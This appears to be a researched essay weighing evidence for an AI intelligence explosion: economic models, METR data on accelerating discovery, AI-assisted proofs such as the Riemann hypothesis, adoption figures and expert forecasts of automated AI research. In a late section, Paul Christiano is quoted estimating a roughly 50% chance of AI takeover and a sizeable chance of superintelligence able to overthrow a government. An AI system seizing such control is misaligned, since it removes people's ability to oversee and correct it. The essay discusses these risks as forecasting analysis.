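In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) uses "singularity" for a sharp and lasting rise in economic growth, which is a different claim from Good's. In his model, this rise depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labour. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes a simulation in which labour stays constant, capital becomes 10% more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between the two is 1.25.

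A simplified calculation shows why growth then accelerates. If capital starts with a third of all income, the ratio of capital's income to labour's grows by about 2% a year. Capital's share reaches 57% after 50 years and 78% after 100. Output grows at 10% times that share, so growth rises from 3.3% a year to 5.7% and then 7.8%, even though innovation does not speed up. With an elasticity below 1, capital's share would shrink and growth would slow, because labour would become the bottleneck.

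Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model and compared them with economic data. In the 2015 version of the paper, four of the six trends ran opposite to the predictions. Productivity growth, for example, was slowing down instead of speeding up. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of all capital were rising as predicted, but slowly. According to the forum summary *Are we approaching the singularity?*, Nordhaus concluded that a singularity would not come before 2100.

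His article appeared almost two years before ChatGPT, so its results describe the economy before language models were widely used. Repeating the tests today would also need care, because spending on data centres raises information technology's share of capital even if AI never improves itself. The predicted rise in that share could therefore happen under the scaling reading too. The tests also cover the whole economy, so they could all fail while AI research was accelerating inside a few companies.

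### Have discoveries sped up?

AI's effects should show up in discoveries sooner than in national statistics. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, published in August 2026, examined whether trends in public records of security flaws, mathematics and algorithms had changed slope since January. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest acceleration was in security. The table converts METR's counts to yearly rates.

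| Software | Flaws disclosed in 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026, to the date given | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share of 2026 flaws credited to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 11 times | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

Part of the rise may come from people searching harder, since Anthropic alone had offered up to $100 million of AI use for finding and fixing flaws. Many of the discoveries were minor. In cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 flaws credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The security company VulnCheck found that the number of known flaws was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number attackers were known to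 have used was only 10% higher. Attacks can come months or years after a flaw is disclosed, so that gap may not last.

METR judged that mathematics had probably accelerated too, but found this hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that papers on the same server did not contain more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that output per author had risen mostly because teams had grown.

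Lists of open problems are a better measure because mathematicians wrote them before AI could influence the choice. Ben Green's list of 100 problems had 13 dated solutions between 2019 and 2025, just under two a year. In the roughly eight months after the list's December 2025 revision, people and AI solved two more problems and half of a third. AI was involved in one of the full solutions and in the half. At the old rate, there would be about a one in eight chance of three or more solutions in that time, so this is weak evidence of acceleration. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no acceleration and no solutions credited to AI.

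METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven series on algorithms. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, none of them credited to AI. In the NanoGPT speedrun contest, AI had contributed five improvements, which made up a fairly small part of the total. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image classifier by about 23%, but people had made gains of that size before.

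The algorithm series matter most for an intelligence explosion, because the software loop consists of better algorithms. They seem to conflict with METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled. Secrecy could explain the difference, since a laboratory that finds a faster way to train models has good reason not to share it. Anthropic also restricts how much its public Claude Fable 5 helps with building frontier models, so outsiders may be working with weaker tools. But secrecy explains little about chess programs. METR calls the flat record somewhat of a puzzle. The record suggests that good AI researchers don't automatically speed up every field whose results a computer can score.

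### The mathematics of October and November

METR's study came out before the largest mathematical results. A year earlier, claims of mathematical results by AI had often turned out to be overstated when checked. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* recounts how OpenAI reported in November 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, when the model had found existing solutions online.

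On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377, while Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706, so we can learn little from the number of discoveries alone. Many came with computer-checked proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

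The most important of these results was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The full Riemann Hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would give the best possible estimates of how prime numbers are distributed. The quasi version is only that the zeros stay a fixed distance from a boundary, but the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta Magazine that most of the consequences already follow from it. He, Alexander Dunn and others have worked through the proof. The AI combined existing techniques, some of which Radziwiłł and Dunn had pioneered, in a way that experts had missed. Dunn calls the proof a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas.

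A proof of the full hypothesis followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released one he had found with Claude. It was written only in Lean, without an ordinary mathematical paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the proof.

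Andrew Sutherland of MIT also published his own checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), he confirmed that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, with no unproved assumptions added. His checks also cover the generalised hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, though not for all wider families. It is very unlikely that all these programs missed the same error.

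Human understanding of the proof lags behind its verification. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said that no human yet fully understands it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but expects the path to rigorous human understanding to be arduous. The rules for its $1 million prize require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance.

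Alpöge's part was large. By his account, he chose the direction, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right analogous case. He says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admits that he has not mastered much of the mathematics. His timeline starts on 6 October, so the work took about six weeks. An Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician had earlier asked Claude to try the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Anthropic reported in August that Claude had produced a new result about the same function but not a proof. The difference between the two attempts suggests that expert direction mattered, though the models may also have improved in between.

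AI may have brought the discovery forward by less than it seems. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, mathematicians learned of a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it without AI for almost 12 years. His former adviser, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The draft is incomplete, and other mathematicians are still checking it. If it holds up, people would have had a proof at about the same time without AI, though AI would still have compressed years of work into weeks.

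The Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, raised similar questions about credit. OpenAI announced a solution in September and, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), formulated it fully in Lean. Lean can check whether the proof is valid, but not whose ideas it uses. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. But Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University were already close to a solution, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started, and Buckmaster says OpenAI used the same approach. On 20 November he and Alpöge announced a stronger result of their own.

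### Why other fields may not follow

AI has an unusual advantage in mathematics because a wrong attempt costs almost nothing. Suppose one idea in a thousand works. If a computer can check each idea for a dollar, a success costs about $1,000. If each idea needs a $10,000 laboratory experiment, a success costs $10 million, and the experiments may take years. An AI that produces promising ideas faster helps much less with laboratory experiments unless it also gets better at choosing which ideas to test.

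AI research lies between these cases. A computer can time a piece of code in seconds, but finding out whether a training method works on the largest models can require an expensive training run. METR's algorithm series also show that being able to check results quickly isn't enough. A field may have few easy gains left, or nobody may have spent much on it. The Riemann proof is therefore strong evidence that AI can contribute to very hard reasoning, but weaker evidence about how fast a laboratory can improve its models. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

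### Firms, profits and jobs

The economy has changed much less than mathematics. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using it in about 2031. Large companies are ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

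These figures don't record how much a firm uses AI, so a company that uses it to summarise emails counts the same as one that has rebuilt its main business around it. Profits may be flat because firms are paying for changes that will bring returns later, or because competition is forcing them to pass the gains on to customers. AI companies' fast-growing revenue shows that customers expect to benefit, but not that they already do.

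Productivity gains also shrink on the way to a finished product, as Demirer and colleagues found for software. Even solid gains could be hard to see in national data. If AI raised output by 5% in firms that produce 22% of the economy's output, total output would rise by 1.1%. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.4% a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

Young workers' employment shows signs of an effect from AI. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is consistent with AI doing the simpler tasks that firms used to give beginners. The gap does not amount to a general loss of jobs, and the figures show nothing like the explosive economic growth that Nordhaus modelled.

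### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) predicted a slow change of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the building of useful applications, and adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. A new model can appear in months, but a hospital has to establish that a tool based on it is safe, fit the tool into its routines and decide who is responsible for mistakes. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it.

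*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* defended the argument in September 2025, partly by distinguishing having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. That example is now dated, because OpenAI's figures for 2026 show business users turning to its frontier models much more often. But the distinction still explains why a survey can find that many firms have AI while few report higher profits.

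AI research could accelerate explosively even if hospitals and insurers are slow to adopt AI. A laboratory can use a new model as soon as it has one, without a sales contract. Its staff understand the technology better than anyone, and a failed experiment rarely harms an outsider. In Anthropic's staff surveys, the productivity gain that employees reported from using AI rose severalfold in about a year. Even if they exaggerate, that is far faster than adoption in the wider economy.

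The reply is right that slow adoption elsewhere is almost no evidence against the software loop. We can't infer whether r is above 1 from the fact that 22% of firms use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor need a different argument there, such as the shortage of chips for experiments or the difficulty of judging open-ended research. Adoption matters much more to the revenue loop, because AI companies need customers to keep paying so that they can buy more chips. If firms saw no profit from AI and cut their spending on it, a laboratory might have to make do with the computing power it already had.

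The reply is much weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the economy. Even if automated research produced far better models within a year, a power company would still need permits, and a drug company would still have to wait for patients to respond to treatment. Better AI could shorten some of these delays, for example by designing smaller trials, but it could not remove them all. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in AI laboratories can therefore accept most of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and factories, at least for the first few years of the explosion.

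## What forecasters and experts expect

Forecasts of when AI will take over AI research, or mental work in general, range from 2027 to the next century. Much of the spread comes from forecasters predicting different events. AI could replace programmers many years before it outperforms every expert, or only months before if an intelligence explosion happens in between.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

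The best-known forecast of an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI agents improve gradually in 2025 and 2026, then become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research substantially. In the resulting explosion, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. The forecasters thought this was close to the most likely course of events, but their median forecast was slower because delays could be very long. FutureSearch (2025), which worked on the scenario's timeline, expected superhuman programmers to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did.

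The group then pushed its dates later. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) reports that the group's December 2025 model put an "automated coder" in May 2031 and superintelligence in July 2034, and attributes the change largely to limits on power, data centres and chips. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted in HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), said that many people had moved their forecasts later during 2025 as they realised how uneven AI's performance was.

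In April 2026 forecast dates started getting earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company has an automated coder once it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The engineers could still be useful at that point, because the company only has to value them less than the AI.

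The group had been estimating this date from METR's time horizons, although nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder needs. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred a method that takes how many times as productive AI makes engineers, subtracts one, and extrapolates the result. If engineers go from 1.5 times as productive with AI to twice as productive, that quantity doubles from 0.5 to 1. Further doublings would make them 3, 5 and 9 times as productive. This method and others changed the forecasts only slightly in August.

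METR's report on Anthropic changed some forecasts a great deal. Five days after it appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

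| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research productivity per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use the group's own simulation, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

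The last method gives the earliest date and is the hardest to trust. The simulation contains many uncertain quantities, so each run produces a different future. Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026, the speed-up they derived from METR's figures. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance in the model. If a model makes present conditions this unlikely, its structure may be wrong, and the remaining runs would then be a poor guide to what comes next. The group looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion.

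Most of the other methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. They also aren't independent, because the productivity surveys, the automation figures and METR's estimate all come from Anthropic. One unusual year at that company could make nearly every date in the table earlier.

The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but three weeks later Anthropic announced its training delay. If 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, it may be hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or the companies deliberately slowed down.

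### Panels and prediction platforms

Larger and more varied groups give much later dates. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. According to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. The definition is demanding, since AI has to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't come this century, so someone with exactly the median expert's views would put the date for even odds some time after 2050.

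*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey in which the research group AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* it didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two events are nearly the same, so most of the 69-year difference must come from the wording of the questions. The survey is also old, and its 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one in the previous survey, conducted only a year before.

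That survey included a question about an argument close to Good's claim, that if AI did nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of those who answered gave it at least a roughly even chance of being broadly correct. The researchers were therefore much more open to an intelligence explosion than their distant dates suggest.

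Metaculus is a prediction platform where anyone can submit a forecast and revise it later. In July 2026, its forecasters predicted that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The weaker system has to pass a set of tests that includes an old video game. The stronger one also has to assemble a model car, so part of the four-year gap reflects forecasters' expectations about robotics.

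| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence | Early 2028 in the scenario |
| The same group's model, December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| The same group's model, December 2025 | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (median) |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
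| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by a demanding definition | 2050 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 2047 (median, if it comes before 2100) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
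| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, including robotics | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

Forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and AGI in 2050 could both be right, because AI research is only one occupation. But few people who expect the first would accept a 23-year gap. They would have to believe that the feedback from AI speeding up AI research soon fades, or that other professions need abilities that automated researchers couldn't build. The panels and Metaculus forecasters answered before METR's report, so their answers don't show what they think now.

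### The joint paper of September 2026

In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

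Rough projections for July 2028 differ widely depending on the trend chosen. If Mythos Preview's horizon of about 16 hours on METR's tasks doubled every 4.3 months, it would reach almost eight months of working time by July 2028. If October's horizon of about 2.2 hours on OpenAI's own research tasks doubled every five months, it would reach only about 40 hours, or one working week, by then. The paper's claim is plausible if research is more like METR's tasks than OpenAI's, and premature otherwise.

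The list of names adds some weight to the claim that an explosion is possible, because people with such different interests could easily have disagreed about it. Hinton and Bengio have warned about AI for years, while Pachocki and Clark help run companies that build it. However, Pachocki's company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so his agreement with a date of mid-2028 is hardly independent confirmation.

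### Who changed their minds

To show how surprising METR's findings were, Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A factor of 1.7 is well above that range. Yet Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete half of certain software tasks that take people years or even decades. The prediction covered only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and AI would still reach 90% reliability only on tasks that take hours or days. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to complete very long programming tasks and still expect it to speed up research only a little.

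The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports that Paul Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, unless developers slow down (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human feedback, led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Mowshowitz notes that Christiano could have described much the same dangers in 2016, but with different timing.

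In three November lectures, Christiano said he expected AI to start automating AI research, as it already has mathematics (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano 2026). The comparison is only partly convincing, because a computer can check a proof but not the choice of a research direction. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. This second forecast is about whether people could keep control, so someone could accept his timeline for automation but reject it.

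Patel had earlier argued that AGI was not around the corner. Mowshowitz explains in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that Patel's doubts concerned continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as a human employee does. In an essay quoted in The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*, Patel now predicts AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030. METR's report can't be the whole reason for the change, because in an interview covered by Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) three weeks before the report, he already thought that systems matching people across all mental work were a couple of years away.

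### Who did not

Mowshowitz thought METR's report only confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He is cautious mainly because small errors in estimating the rate of an accelerating process lead to large errors in the predicted dates.

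The commentator Prakash Narayanan expects recursive self-improvement within a year but doubts that it will be very powerful. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a November debate hosted by Shapira, he compared the feared scenario to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that AI still has to run in data centres, that somebody has to pay for each one, and that no single AI can dominate the future in a market with many competitors. Like Thorstad's bottleneck objection, this argument is stronger against feedback that needs new chips than against the software loop.

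Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, gave a summer keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He thinks the normal-technology framework holds unless a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement occurs, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. METR's findings are therefore more relevant to his exception than to his main argument. The political writer Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but asks why the growth and job losses that should have followed haven't appeared.

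Naam, whose essay on the feedback predates METR's report, conceded that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so. Noah Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic about the explosion but thinks AI will probably be strongly superhuman in most respects soon, whether or not it happens.

Ege Erdil, whose work on research returns supplied some of the estimates of feedback strength, told Patel in an earlier interview that he expected AI to become able to do literally everything a remote worker does in about 2045. Tamay Besiroglu's estimate was five years or 20% sooner. Both estimates are for AI that can do every task, and it could take over most remote work long before it could do the last few.

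Forecasts have differed even within the *AI 2027* team. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, gave a 25% chance in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, with the chance rising to 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gave only an even chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of becoming able to. He called recursive self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, since nobody knows what happens when research talent far exceeds the available compute. He wrote that progress could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

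### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in. The scenario's takeoff runs from the start to the end of 2027, 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

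The individual results vary widely. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew 1.04 times as fast as one path from the group's original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve the group had published, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer measure because readers saw the published curve.

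The worst miss was on AI's uplift to research, the quantity that matters most for an intelligence explosion. Second Thoughts points out that, by the group's own estimate, this uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% mainly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's contribution at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's help probably did grow quickly in 2026, but the two grades also rest on different evidence, the first on the group's own estimates and the second on METR's study of a single company.

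Experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was still substantially underestimating progress. Experts have also been too optimistic at times. Respondents to a 2025 survey cited by Lifland and Kokotajlo expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that year, and the best score was 81%. But the same respondents underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

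These records are a good reason to distrust the panels' most distant dates, which come from people who have tended to underestimate how well AI would do on tests. The records are weaker support for an explosion in 2027, because the group that predicted one overestimated in 2025 how much AI would help researchers.

### How much opinion adds

Forecasters can weigh things that no formula covers, such as whether a model that codes very well will soon learn to choose good experiments. Some also know things they can't publish. According to Hot Air, Patel recalls an Anthropic employee who expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months. The employee cited inside information but would not say what it was. Outsiders can't check such a claim, and it may be based on the same records that METR examined.

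Agreement among forecasters means little if they have all read the same report. Suppose ten people each give an event a 25% chance, then raise their estimates to 40% because METR's evidence doubles the odds. Someone who has already seen that evidence should still say 40% after hearing from all ten. If each of the ten had found separate evidence of the same strength, the combined evidence would raise the probability above 99%. Most of the people who changed their minds in November look much more like the first group.

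Selection also skews which opinions get heard. People who expect AI to change the world soon are more likely to join an AI laboratory or spend their careers forecasting it, and well-known sceptics who change their minds usually get more publicity than those who don't. Broad surveys avoid some of this bias, but many of their respondents have spent little time on the question, which may be why a change of wording can move their answers by decades.

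Forecasts are more useful when they include predictions that can be proven wrong early. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research credited Anthropic with making a prediction at all but wished it had been more precise and had included intermediate steps. The forecasts for 2027 would benefit from the same changes. If the forecasters stated how large a speed-up they expect at Anthropic by the spring, others could check that prediction months before the forecast date for the superhuman researcher.
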